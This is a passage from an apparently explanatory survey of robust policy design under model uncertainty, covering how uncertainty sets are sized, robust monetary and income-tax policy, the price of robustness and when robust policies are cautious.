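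For two normal distributions whose means are w standard deviations apart, QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, gives the general formula:

detection error probability = Φ( −|w| √T / 2 )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The relative entropy per observation is w²/2. With 100 regions and a cut-off of 0.2, w is 0.168, so the radius is 0.014 and the set contains average falls from about 2.2% to 3.8%. The table shows how far the set extends on either side of the nominal 3%, in percentage points.

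| Regions | Cut-off of 0.2 | Cut-off of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Hansen, Sargent and Wang, in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, use detection error probabilities to limit the single parameter that governs how much robustness a planner wants. For a policy designer with Hansen and Sargent's penalty θ, the procedure would be:

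1. Choose a θ, then find the robust policy and its worst-case model.
2. Simulate many data sets of the available size from the nominal model and from the worst-case model.
3. Count how often a likelihood test picks the wrong model.
4. If the error rate is below the cut-off, raise θ to restrain the adversary. If it is above, lower θ.

Researchers should not simply copy a θ from one study to another. The QuantEcon lecture compares two models of US consumption over 235 quarters, one in which shocks are permanent and one in which they gradually fade. To keep the detection error probability the same, θ must be a fifth as large in the second model, because an adversary gains less from distorting shocks that fade.

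The cut-off of 0.2 is still a convention, and it does not depend on what is at stake. The set includes a harmless rival model with an error probability of 21% but excludes a disastrous one with 19%. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* ties the radius to a test at a chosen future date, which a planner may find easier to judge. The set contains every model that the test could not distinguish from the nominal one with enough power. For instance, if a government planned to review a tax after five years, the tax's designer could prepare for the errors that the review would probably miss.

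### Planning for the public's worst beliefs

A central bank's results depend on what people expect it to do, and it cannot be sure that they expect what its model predicts. Woodford (2005), in *Robustly Optimal Monetary Policy with Near-Rational Expectations*, finds the best policy when people's beliefs may be wrong, but not wildly wrong. In his model,

π_t = κ x_t + β Ê_t[π_{t+1}] + u_t

where π is inflation, x is the output gap, u is a shock to firms' costs and Ê is the public's expectation. If people expect high inflation next period, firms raise prices now, and the bank has to accept either more inflation or less output.

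In Woodford's model, people know what inflation will be in each situation but may misjudge how likely each situation is. The bank looks for the beliefs that would harm it most. It can limit this search by capping the beliefs' relative entropy or by penalizing it, and Woodford uses a penalty. Beliefs with low relative entropy are plausible because people would need a lot of experience to discover the error.

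He prefers this to assuming that people learn in a specific way. A bank that was certain how people form mistaken forecasts could design a policy to exploit those mistakes, but the policy would work only if people kept making them.

When costs rise unexpectedly, the best policy under fully rational expectations lets inflation rise for a while and commits the bank to below-normal inflation afterwards. The promise of lower inflation restrains price rises today. One might think that a bank unsure of being believed should rely less on such promises. Woodford finds that it should make stronger ones:

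- Inflation rises less when the shock arrives. The more inflation reacts to surprises, the more room people have to misjudge it.
- The later period of low inflation lasts longer. Under rational expectations, prices eventually return to where they would have been without the shock. With robustness they end up lower, in one numerical example by about twice the initial rise.
- The long-run inflation target stays at zero.
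- Commitment becomes more valuable. A bank that decides afresh each period already produces too much inflation and reacts too strongly to shocks, and fear of mistaken beliefs makes both problems worse. If the fear is strong enough, no stable policy of this kind exists.

A tax designer might learn something similar, since a schedule that changes sharply after unexpected events gives taxpayers more to be wrong about. Woodford derives a policy for each value of θ but does not say how large the set of beliefs should be.

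### Confidence regions, experts and adaptive randomization

If researchers have estimated a behavioural parameter, they can use its confidence interval as the set. For the mean of a normal distribution, this is nearly the same as the detection method. The usual 95% interval corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.16.

With several parameters, researchers should avoid combining the separate intervals into a box, because an adversary will often choose a corner, and the corners are far from the best guess. If ten estimates have independent errors, the corners are 6.2 standard errors away, while a joint 95% region extends only 4.3.

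A confidence region also assumes that the model has the right form. In *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, Bonhomme and Weidner (2018) widen confidence intervals to allow for a model that is slightly wrong in a way the researchers specify. They use detection error probabilities to decide how wrong the model could be.

Expert judgement can cover responses that nobody has measured, such as a new way to hide income. Lockwood and colleagues used a survey of economists to build a probability distribution, and the same survey could supply the endpoints of a range. But experts who have read the same studies may be wrong in the same direction, and if the range includes every expert's most extreme answer, one person can determine the worst case.

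Roboticists have automated part of the choice with adaptive domain randomization, which fits the training distribution to real data so engineers don't have to guess the ranges. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) compares online and offline methods. Online methods repeatedly train a controller in simulation, run it on the real robot and adjust the distribution. Offline methods fit the distribution once, to existing recordings.

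Online methods need the current controller to be good enough to collect useful data. A robot arm that never touches an object, for example, collects no data about the object's weight. Offline methods are safer but can learn only from what the recordings contain. A government would probably have to work offline, from past tax records.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that a distribution fitted by maximum likelihood approaches the true parameters as data accumulate. One condition is that the data can identify those parameters. If two values of η would have produced the same tax records, we cannot tell them apart by collecting more of those records.

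### When the worst case can change at every step

Most theory of robust reinforcement learning uses rectangular sets, which let the adversary choose the worst model for each situation separately. In symbols, the full set P is the product of one set for each state s:

P = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_S

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the problem is easier to solve when the adversary picks a model in each state, much as an ordinary agent picks an action. Without this structure, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general.

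The earlier subsidy example showed that rectangular sets remove a designer's reason to learn. They can also make a good policy look bad when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a tax policy will be in force for one boom year and one recession year, with these results:

| People | Boom | Recession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Impatient | 100 | 40 | 140 |

If people's patience does not change, the policy guarantees a welfare of 140. A rectangular set also allows people to be patient in the boom and impatient in the recession, in which case welfare is only 100. With that set, the designer would prefer a policy that yields 60 every year, because it guarantees 120.

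Even when behaviour varies from year to year, a very bad response every year is unlikely. If each of ten years has an independent one-in-twenty chance of a very bad response, the chance of ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. A rectangular set that includes the bad response in each year also includes the case where all ten occur.

Some uncertainty sets are less extreme than others. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the most common kind treats the errors for each combination of state and action as independent, although errors within a state are often correlated. A set that is rectangular only across states can represent those correlations. Sets for games with several players usually still treat the errors as independent. For example, in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online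 Interaction* (2025), Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues let the adversary choose separately for each step, state and combination of the players' actions.

Another option is to give the adversary a single budget of relative entropy for the whole future, as in one criterion that QuantEcon describes. A large distortion in one year then leaves less of the budget for other years.

### Margins that shrink as evidence arrives

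A designer that keeps collecting data can start with a large set and reduce it. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, calculate what this costs an organisation that pays people to label images. The organisation does not know the right labels, so it pays two people when their labels agree and fines them the same amount when they disagree. The effort of looking at an image counts as a loss of 0.1 for each person.

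If both people are right 90% of the time, the smallest payment that makes honest work worthwhile is 5/32, or about 0.16, and each person earns exactly 0.1 on average. But if they are right only 80% of the time, they agree less often, expect to earn 0.056 and stop working. A payment of 1 keeps them honest at any shared accuracy above about 66%. The table shows two cases between these.

| Lowest accuracy covered | Payment for agreeing | Average pay if accuracy is 90% |
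|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 85% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 66% | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The general result has the same shape. If ε is the size of the set, the extra cost of robustness is at most

c · Aε / (1 − Bε)

where c is the cost of effort, and A and B depend mainly on how well one person's label predicts another's. For small sets the bound is roughly proportional to ε. As ε approaches 1/B it grows without limit, and beyond that point the method offers no guarantee.

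The organisation therefore begins by checking labels against an expert's answers until the uncertainty set is small enough. It then estimates how often people agree and sets payments with a safety margin. It updates the estimate after each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the last. The margin shrinks as the estimates improve. Over T tasks, the total overpayment grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the average overpayment. Han and colleagues prove that no method that reliably keeps people honest can do much better.

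In 1,000 simulated runs of a million tasks each, lying or guessing would never have paid more than honest work. The simulated workers were always honest, so the runs tested the incentives but not how people respond to them. The expert also had to label roughly the first 100,000 images, which would be a long warm-up for a policy that changes once a year.

### Data from old policies

The labelling method can shrink its set safely because people's accuracy does not depend on the payment rule, as long as they work honestly. But taxpayers change their behaviour when the tax changes, so data gathered under old taxes can only be used to size the set for those taxes. Suppose two models predict identical behaviour at tax rates of 20% to 40%, but in one of them high earners emigrate when the rate reaches 60%. If all past rates were between 20% and 40%, the detection error probability is 0.5, and more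 data from those rates would not lower it.

Bonhomme and Weidner study a case of this kind. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families whose children attended school. Economists had estimated a model of schooling from villages without the programme and used it to predict the programme's effect. If taking part carries a stigma that changes how families value school, data from those villages are not enough to make the prediction, because they would look the same however large the stigma was. Including every level of stigma the data could not rule out would make the uncertainty set too large to be useful, while leaving stigma out would make it too small.

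Mexico had assigned villages to the programme at random, so economists could compare the model's predictions with what happened in the villages that received the money. A tax designer can't make that kind of comparison until a government tries the tax.

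## Income tax under three kinds of uncertainty

Making an income tax robust to uncertainty can mean raising top rates or lowering them. Lockwood and colleagues average over uncertain values of the elasticity of taxable income and recommend higher tax rates on high earners. Bhandari, Borovička and Yao (2025), in *Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity*, plan for the worst-case distribution of skills and recommend lower rates at the top. Vairo (2025), in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*, plans for the worst-case set of ways to earn an income and recommends marginal rates that never fall as income rises. None of these studies uses an AI designer, but their models are simple enough to show why the recommendations differ.

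### The standard model

All three build on a model that the economist James Mirrlees published in 1971. People differ in how much they produce per hour, and each decides how much to work. The government sees incomes but not abilities, so it has to tax income. It sets a marginal rate for every income level and pays everyone the same grant, to maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities within its budget.

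If the government raises the marginal rate at one income level, everyone above that level pays more tax, but only people at that level have a new reason to earn less. The best rate is therefore high where many people earn more and few earn about that much. For the highest incomes, this reasoning leads to Saez's formula. If the government puts no weight on extra money for the richest people, the formula becomes

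τ = 1 / (1 + a·e)

where e is the elasticity and a describes how quickly high incomes thin out. Economists usually assume that high incomes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a is constant and each doubling of income divides the number of people above it by 2^a. In 2011 Peter Diamond and Saez set a at 1.5 and e at 0.25, which gives a top rate of 73%. If high incomes thin out faster than this, a keeps rising with income and the best rate falls towards zero.

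### Averaging over elasticities

Economists disagree about e partly because most studies measure how people respond within five years, while the best tax depends on the long-term response. Lockwood and colleagues therefore combined published estimates with a pilot survey of public finance economists, giving each respondent equal weight. Bhandari and colleagues, who later reused the survey, report answers from below 0.1 to above 2.0, averaging about 0.59. With a at 1.5, the formula gives a top rate of 87% if e is 0.1 and 25% if e is 2.0.

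For each possible elasticity, Lockwood and colleagues worked out which abilities would produce today's incomes under today's taxes. All the cases therefore match current data and differ only in what happens when taxes change.

When the elasticity is uncertain, the best tax rate differs from the one the formula gives for the average elasticity. Suppose a government wants as much revenue as possible from a flat tax on a group of high earners, who now earn 100 in total and pay 40%. Their elasticity, e, is either 0.2 or 1.0, with equal probability. If e were known, the best rate would be 1/(1 + e), so the average of 0.6 gives 62.5%. The best rate is instead about 66%, because more of the taxed income comes from the case in which people respond weakly. At that rate, the group would earn 89 if e were 0.2 and only 57 if it were 1.0. Weighting the two elasticities by these incomes gives an average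 of about 0.51, which the formula turns into a rate of about 66%.

For a flat tax t in the full model, Lockwood and colleagues derive

t / (1 − t) = D / ( ē [ 1 + Cov(e/ē, y/ȳ) ] )

Here D measures how much society gains from redistribution, ē is the average elasticity, y is average income in each case and ȳ is its average across cases. Even averaging can either raise or lower the tax, depending on the sign of the covariance. In the example the covariance is −0.15, which raises the tax. If the government were cutting taxes, a high elasticity would go with high incomes, so the covariance would be positive and averaging would lower the rate.

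Applied to the United States, averaging raised marginal rates on incomes above $100,000 by about 7 percentage points, compared with a policy based on the best single estimates. People with lower incomes paid 1 to 5 points less of their income in tax. The expected gain was worth 0.7% of consumption, or $138 billion a year. This version requires the budget to balance only on average across the cases, so the government can overspend if the elasticity turns out to be high. When the budget had to balance in every case, with the grant absorbing any shortfall, marginal rates rose by about 5 points and the gain fell to 0.2%, or $37 billion. The smaller figure seems more realistic, since governments have no insurance against taxpayers responding more than expected.

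### Preparing for a shortage of high earners

Bhandari and colleagues start from a nominal distribution of skills with a Pareto tail, based on US survey data. An imaginary adversary can change how many people have each skill level, but pays Hansen and Sargent's entropy penalty for doing so. For each skill level z, it multiplies the number of people by a factor proportional to

exp( −[ U(z) + μ T(z) ] / θ )

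where U is the utility of people with that skill, T is the tax they pay, μ is the value of a unit of revenue and θ is the size of the penalty.

At high incomes, the tax term usually dominates. If the adversary halves the number of people who pay $1 million, relative to those who pay nothing, the same formula cuts the number who pay $10 million to about a thousandth. This ignores U, which would make the cut larger. The penalty for shrinking a group depends on how many people are in it, not on how much tax they pay, so the adversary can remove a few very rich people with little penalty and do a lot of damage to the budget. It gains little from adding poor people, because the grant already protects them.

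This is also why the top rate tends to zero. If the marginal rate settled at some positive level, tax payments would grow in proportion to income, and the adversary would make the number of high earners fall much faster with income than in a Pareto distribution. The parameter a in Saez's formula would then grow without limit, so the best rate would be zero, which contradicts the assumption. The only consistent solution is a rate that keeps falling as income rises. At very high incomes, each tenfold increase in income cuts the rate by about two thirds. The result holds however small the government's doubts are, though with smaller doubts the decline happens at higher incomes.

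To choose θ, Bhandari and colleagues imagined a government that sets a tax schedule for five years. They fitted an income distribution to US tax data for each year from 1966 to 2015, rescaling incomes so that the average was the same every year. For every five-year window, they found the smallest entropy ball that contained all five distributions. They used the smallest of these balls to avoid exaggerating the uncertainty.

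With that set, the marginal rate peaks at 57.5% for people who earn 7.5 times the average income, or about $375,000 in the 2024 version by Bhandari and colleagues. It falls to 55% at 20 times the average and about 41% at 100 times. Without the adversary, the rates at those two incomes would be about 68% and 70%. High earners work more under the lower rates, so output is about 2% higher than without the adversary, while the grant to the poorest is about 8% lower. If the nominal distribution turns out to be right, the government collects more than it planned to spend, by 3.2% of total income.

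The general conclusion is better supported than the zero top rate. When Bhandari and colleagues replaced relative entropy with a measure of distance that keeps the Pareto tail, the rate was 59% at 100 times average income and levelled off at about 58%. In a 2023 draft, they sized the set differently, using a detection error probability of 10%, and found a similar peak of 55%. With much larger sets, the peak fell as low as 30% and the grant halved.

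A more basic reason for doubt is that the adversary makes very high incomes rarer, while over the fifty years of data they mostly became more common relative to the average. An entropy ball wide enough to contain the changes that happened also contains changes in the opposite direction, whether or not those are likely.

### The same elasticities under a different rule

Bhandari and colleagues disagree with Lockwood and colleagues about both what is uncertain and how to handle it. The table isolates the second disagreement by keeping the two possible elasticities from the earlier example and changing only the decision rule.

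| Rule | Tax rate | Revenue if elasticity is 0.2 | Revenue if elasticity is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the average elasticity | 62.5% | 56.9 | 39.1 |
| Bayesian averaging | 66% | 58.9 | 37.4 |
| Minimax regret | 67% | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Maxmin | 50% | 48.2 | 41.7 |

Averaging and minimax regret raise the tax because there is much to gain if people respond weakly. Maxmin lowers it because revenue is lowest if they respond strongly.

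Bhandari and colleagues found the same reversal in their full model. They took the distribution of elasticities from the economists' survey, assumed at first that it was the same at every income, and let the adversary change it. Replacing a single elasticity of 0.59 with the survey's distribution raised the top rate, as Lockwood and colleagues had found. Adding the adversary lowered it from about 68% to 37% at 20 times average income and 24% at 100 times.

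In this worst case, the people who pay the most tax are also the most responsive. Bhandari and colleagues set the penalty so that people earning about $5 million have an average elasticity close to 3. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu had estimated 2.6 to 3.0 for such people after California raised its top rates in 2012. An elasticity near 3 may be too high for a national tax, since it is easier to leave California than the United States. But income data alone could not rule out this worst case, because the worst case produces almost the same distribution of incomes as the nominal model.

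The maxmin rate also depends on the current tax. In the example, it is 50% if the group now pays 40%, but if the group already paid 60%, it would stay at 60%. The worst case for any increase is that people respond strongly and earn much less, and the worst case for any cut is that they respond weakly and barely earn more. An adversary that controls how people respond to a change can therefore make almost any existing policy look prudent. In the full model, the top rate tends to 14% when Bhandari and colleagues assume that there is currently no tax, and to 35% when they assume a current flat rate of 35%.

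### Preparing for unknown ways to earn

In Mirrlees's model, a person who works a given number of hours earns a definite income. Vairo lets people choose among income opportunities, each of which requires some effort and has a range of possible earnings. The government knows some of the opportunities open to each worker, but cannot rule out any others. It chooses the tax schedule with the highest guaranteed value of welfare plus revenue.

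Suppose income can be at most 200, and the tax is 50% on the first 100 and nothing above that. A worker with a safe job that pays 100 keeps 50. A risky job pays 200 with a probability of one third and otherwise nothing. A worker who wins pays 50 in tax and keeps 150, so the average is again 50. If the odds were slightly better, a worker who cares only about average after-tax income would take the risky job. Average output would fall by about a third and average revenue from 50 to about 17, with almost no benefit to the worker.

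The tax causes this problem because its marginal rate falls as income rises. A worker who swings between very low and very high incomes pays less on average than one who steadily earns the amount in between. High earners in the AI Economist exploited this without gambling, by bunching their income into alternate years. With a flat tax of 25%, the worker keeps 75 from the safe job and will accept a gamble only if it pays at least 100 on average. The government can then count on 25 in revenue instead of 17, and the worker is better off too. However, if no risky job exists, the flat tax raises 25 instead of 50. Vairo proves that any schedule with falling marginal rates has a replacement of this kind, which never does worse in the worst case for either workers' welfare or revenue.

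A flat tax is enough to stop the gambling. The reason for rising rates is that some workers are more productive than others. If all workers have the same known job, with income y and effort cost φ, and the government cares only about revenue, the best flat rate in the worst case is

τ = 1 − √(φ/y)

For a job that pays 100 and takes 25 in effort, the tax rate is 50%. If the job takes only 9 in effort, the rate is 70%. The elasticity does not appear in the formula because the government worries that workers will find an easier job that pays less, which is more tempting when the known job takes a lot of effort. The government would like to charge more productive workers a higher rate, but it can't see who they are, so it puts higher rates on higher incomes.

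Vairo's main theorem is that some schedule with marginal rates that never fall as income rises is optimal in the worst case, whatever the distribution of productivity and however much the government values equality. A flat tax meets this condition, so the theorem alone does not imply high taxes on the rich. But if the government values equality and the most productive workers need almost no effort, the top rate approaches 100%. Bhandari and colleagues also use a worst-case rule, but their top rate tends to zero.

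The theorem assumes that workers don't mind risk. If they dislike it, the guarantee applies to the utility they get from their after-tax income, and tax rates may fall as income rises. The theorem also allows for a very wide set of possible opportunities, although the result needs only one extra gamble with two outcomes. Vairo expects the best tax to be close to the standard one if the government considers only small departures from Mirrlees's model.

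### What to put in the uncertainty set

The table separates the decision rule from the object of uncertainty.

| Study | Uncertain | Rule | Recommended tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood and colleagues | Elasticity | Averaging | Top rates 5 to 7 points higher |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Elasticity at each income | Maxmin with a penalty | Top rates much lower |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Number of people at each skill level | Maxmin with a penalty | Rates that peak, then fall |
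| Vairo | Income opportunities | Maxmin | Rates that never fall |

The first two rows differ mainly because of the rule, and the last two because of what the adversary can change. The second difference is harder to resolve by compromise. A schedule that peaks at 57.5% and then falls protects the budget if high earners turn out to be rare, but gives them a reason to gamble. Rising rates remove that reason but make the budget depend more on a small number of people.

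Anyone who builds an uncertainty set into a simulator chooses which kinds of uncertainty the policy trains against, perhaps without noticing. In an economy like the AI Economist's, an adversary that sets workers' building skills can create a shortage of high earners. One that sets η changes how strongly workers respond to taxes. Neither can introduce a risky job unless the researchers add it to the list of actions. Zhao and colleagues' adversary changed how simulated workers behaved but not how skilled they were, so they did not train their robust tax against a shortage of skill.

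Researchers can test whether each kind of uncertainty raises or lowers taxes by training a separate designer against each, with the same decision rule, and comparing the resulting taxes with those designed for the nominal model. If two kinds have opposite effects, a designer trained against both will mostly guard against the one that can do more damage within its range. The researchers' choice of ranges may then determine whether the tax on high earners rises or falls, so those ranges need the strongest evidence.

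## What robustness costs when the main model is right

A policy designed for many behavioural models usually yields less welfare than a specialized one if the nominal model, the researchers' best guess, turns out to be right. Researchers call this loss the price of robustness. If m₀ is the nominal model and π_R is the robust policy,

price = max_π W(π, m₀) − W(π_R, m₀)

The loss from using a robust policy when the nominal model is right is that policy's regret under the model. In the earlier example with three policies and three models, if model 1 is nominal, this loss is 15 for policy B and 40 for policy C.

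Designing for robustness can reduce performance only slightly when the main model is right. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares robust and ordinary controllers on small, randomly generated problems. The robust controllers performed far better in the worst case and not substantially worse under the nominal model.

The benefit can also be small. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), robust planning raised the worst-case score only from 85.5 to 86.6 when the errors in different situations were unrelated. When a few shared factors caused all the errors, the ordinary policy already scored 90.0 in the worst case, and robust planning did not improve on it. The ordinary policy's worst-case score is therefore worth checking before training a robust policy.

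### Losses from training and from a limited designer

The formula compares the best possible policies, but researchers only have the ones that training produced. Robust training is harder because the simulated population keeps changing, so after the same number of episodes a robust designer may be further from its best policy. The measured loss would then include the effect of poor training as well as the loss from robustness itself.

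The true loss in performance from robustness cannot be negative, because no policy beats the best one for the nominal model. In the matrix game that Zhao and colleagues used, however, the robust designers had an apparent loss of about −120 against the original players. The negative value must come from differences in training or from chance. Researchers can estimate the effect of training by running the robust algorithm with only the nominal model in the uncertainty set and comparing the result with ordinary training. Any difference between the two is not due to robustness.

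A designer may also be too limited to suit several populations. If one population needs a steep tax schedule and another a flat one, a small neural network might learn a compromise even when its inputs identify the population. Researchers can test for this by giving the designer the population's parameters as an input. An ideal designer would then do as well on each population as a specialist trained on that population alone. If the real designer does worse, it needs a larger network or more training, and relaxing the robustness standard would not fix the problem.

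### Preparing for some errors instead of all

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim showed in *The Price of Robustness* (2004) that a robust solution can sacrifice much less performance if it gives up full worst-case protection. Their method protects against a limited number of errors at once, because when there are many independent errors, they are rarely all harmful.

Suppose a government must decide how much to spend before it collects revenue from 100 regions. It expects 10 from each, but any region might pay from 8 to 12. If it trusts its forecast, it spends 1,000. If it prepares for every region to pay 8, it spends 800, so the price of robustness is a 20% cut in spending. If it prepares for only 25 regions to pay 8, it spends 950 and the price is 5%. If the forecast errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that revenue falls below 950 is under 1%.

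The number of errors to prepare for grows roughly with the square root of the number of regions. With 2,000 regions, preparing for about 105 low payments gives the same protection and lowers performance by about 1% when the main model is right.

These savings depend on the errors being independent. If the researchers have misjudged η, the risk-aversion parameter, for the whole country, all the regions may fall short at once and the government may collect only 800. The method works much better for local surprises, such as a factory closing, than for a mistake in an assumption that applies to every simulated worker.

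### When the robust tax is worth its price

In the tax experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the robust policy scored 11 points, or 3%, below the ordinary one on the expected population, but 41 points above it on more risk-averse workers, with an η of 0.27. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and the second has probability p. The robust policy then has the higher average if

41p > 11(1 − p), or p > 11/52 ≈ 21%

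The break-even probability of 21% is very uncertain. The loss is 11 ± 9 and the gain is 41 ± 16, and these published standard errors give the break-even probability a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The way the researchers selected their robust designers probably also inflated the gain, and a smaller gain would raise the break-even probability.

The answer also depends on the alternative policy. The table shows the robust policy's score minus that of each alternative.

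| Alternative | Expected population | η of 0.27 | Probability of the second population at which the robust policy is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI Economist | −11 | +41 | Above 21% |
| Saez's formula | −6 | −25 | None |
| US federal rates | +40 | +14 | Any |
| No taxes | +49 | +2 | Any |

A government that could use Saez's formula would have no reason to choose the robust policy if it worried only about more risk-averse workers, but it could have one if it worried about less risk-averse workers. When workers' η is 0.11, the robust policy scores 49 points more than Saez's formula, so it has the higher average score if the probability that workers are like this is above 11%.

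The calculation also counts a point of welfare equally in both populations, although the risk-averse one has much less welfare to begin with. The 41-point gain raises its welfare by a third. A planner who averages the logarithm of welfare, and so cares about percentage changes, would prefer the robust policy to the ordinary one once p exceeds about 9%.

### Robust policies are not always cautious

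People often expect robust policies to be cautious. Rawat describes agents trained against an adversary as more conservative, and gives the example of walking robots that keep their centre of gravity low. In economics, the classic argument for caution comes from William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), in which a planner is unsure how strongly a policy works.

Suppose employment will be x below its target, and a subsidy r leaves a shortfall of

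y = x − (k + e) r

Here k is the subsidy's expected effect per unit, and e is an error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The subsidy that minimizes the average of y² is

r = x / (k + σ²/k)

If x is 10 and k is 1, the best subsidy is 10 when k is known exactly and 8 when σ is 0.5. A larger subsidy makes the result more variable, so the planner accepts an average shortfall of 2 to reduce that variation. Uncertainty about x would not change the subsidy.

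Barlevy solves the same problem for a maxmin planner who knows only the range of e. The best subsidy balances the largest possible shortfall against the largest possible overshoot, which gives these results when x is 10 and k is 1:

| Range of e | Robust subsidy | Largest possible miss | Miss if e is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| −0.99 to 0.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
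| −1.01 to 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The planner responds weakly if the subsidy might be far too powerful, and strongly if it might be far too weak. In the last row, the subsidy might reduce employment, so the planner does nothing. A tiny change in the range therefore moves the subsidy from 13.2 to 0. The largest possible miss barely changes, but the miss under the nominal model triples.

Early studies of robust monetary policy mostly recommended stronger responses. Barlevy attributes this to asymmetries in the problems they studied, though some economists had concluded that robustness itself was the cause. One such asymmetry arises when shocks might last a long time. Suppose a fraction ρ of each year's shortfall carries over to the next, and the planner must choose a fixed fraction of last year's shortfall to offset. If ρ is known to be 0.7, the best choice is 0.7. If ρ could be anywhere from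 0.5 to 0.9, a maxmin planner offsets about 0.77, because shortfalls grow larger when they persist. A planner who averages over 0.5 and 0.9 with equal weights offsets even more, about 0.82, so the stronger response does not come from a focus on the worst case.

Caution can also backfire when people anticipate it. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2019) studies a central bank that is unsure how strongly interest rates affect inflation. Suppose everyone foresees a shock that would lower inflation by 2 points, and a one-point cut in the real interest rate raises inflation by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If people expect the bank to respond cautiously, they expect lower inflation. That expectation lowers inflation further and forces the bank to cut more. In the paper's simplest model, the bank cuts by the full 2 points,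 but inflation is still half a point below target. A bank that ignored its uncertainty would make the same cut and hit the target. Dupraz and colleagues also note that Brainard's paper contained cases where uncertainty calls for a stronger response.

With two goals, a robust policy can be aggressive about one and relaxed about the other. In another of Barlevy's examples, a shock raises inflation, and the bank can offset it only by reducing output:

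inflation = λ × output gap + shock

Suppose the bank gives equal weight to squared inflation and the squared output gap. If λ is 1, it responds to a one-point shock by accepting inflation of 0.5 points and an output gap of −0.5%. If λ might be as low as 0.5, reducing inflation could require a much larger fall in output, so the robust bank accepts inflation of 0.8 points. If λ turns out to be 1, the output gap is only −0.2%.

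### Who bears the loss

In that example, people who might have lost their jobs benefit from the robust policy, while people living on fixed incomes lose from higher inflation. A single figure for the overall loss doesn't show who gains and who loses. The robust income tax that Bhandari and colleagues calculated, for instance, raised output but lowered the grant to the poorest.

The welfare measure determines whether such a loss counts. With four workers, equality multiplied by productivity, the AI Economist's main measure, equals

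2 × (poorest income) + 4/3 × (second) + 2/3 × (third) + 0 × (richest)

One worker's loss can therefore disappear behind another's gain. Suppose the nominal model is right and two policies produce these incomes:

| Policy | Poorest | Second | Third | Richest | Total | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 140 | 107 |
| Robust | 17 | 33 | 43 | 50 | 143 | 107 |

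Choosing the robust policy causes no loss of welfare by the AI Economist's measure, and it raises total income. But it lowers the poorest worker's income by 3, or 15%, so it is the worse policy if welfare means the income of the poorest worker.

Zhao and colleagues' tax scores combine everyone's income, so they do not show which workers lost when welfare fell by 11 points. Researchers could report each group's income under the main model, or require that no group lose more than a fixed amount.

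### Ways to lower the price

One remedy is to choose a softer criterion than maxmin. A designer can blend nominal and worst-case welfare:

(1 − w) W(π, m₀) + w min_m W(π, m)

In the three-policy example, with model 1 as the nominal model, the designer picks A if w is below 0.33, B if w is between 0.33 and 0.76, and C if w is higher. There is some evidence from monetary policy that softer criteria help. Levin and Williams's worst-case interest-rate rule had a large loss in the backward-looking model. Their equal-weight rule avoided that loss and did only slightly worse in the mixed model.

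Researchers do not have to choose one value of w in advance. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, developed a way to compute every efficient compromise when only the rewards are uncertain. A compromise is efficient if improving either nominal or worst-case performance would weaken the other. A government could use the whole set to see how much protection each further loss of nominal welfare would provide.

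Another remedy is to cap the price directly:

max_π min_m W(π, m), subject to W(π, m₀) ≥ (1 − δ) max_π′ W(π′, m₀)

Here δ is the largest share of nominal welfare that the government is willing to give up. In the example, a cap of 10% leads to A, 15% to B and 40% to C. A cap is easier to explain than a weight or an entropy penalty, and it limits how much nominal welfare the government gives up to guard against an implausible worst case. *Light Robustness* (Fischetti and Monaci, 2009) tested a method based on this idea on random and real-world planning problems. Its solutions were sometimes about as good as those of more elaborate methods, and took less work to formulate and compute.

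A designer can also set a minimum for worst-case welfare and maximize welfare under the main model while meeting that minimum. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) train controllers this way in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm gives robustness more weight when estimated worst-case performance is below the minimum and less when it is above. Most earlier methods of this type keep the weight fixed, so researchers have to find a good value by trial and error.

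Setting a minimum can also lead the designer to a compromise that no fixed weight would. If policy B yielded 80 under model 1 and 35 in the worst case, the designer would not choose B at any value of w, but would choose it if the policy had to yield at least 30 in the worst case. However, Andam and colleagues protect controllers from small errors in the controllers' observations, and their algorithm relies on approximate bounds on the damage those errors can do. A tax designer would need similar bounds for errors in the behavioural model.

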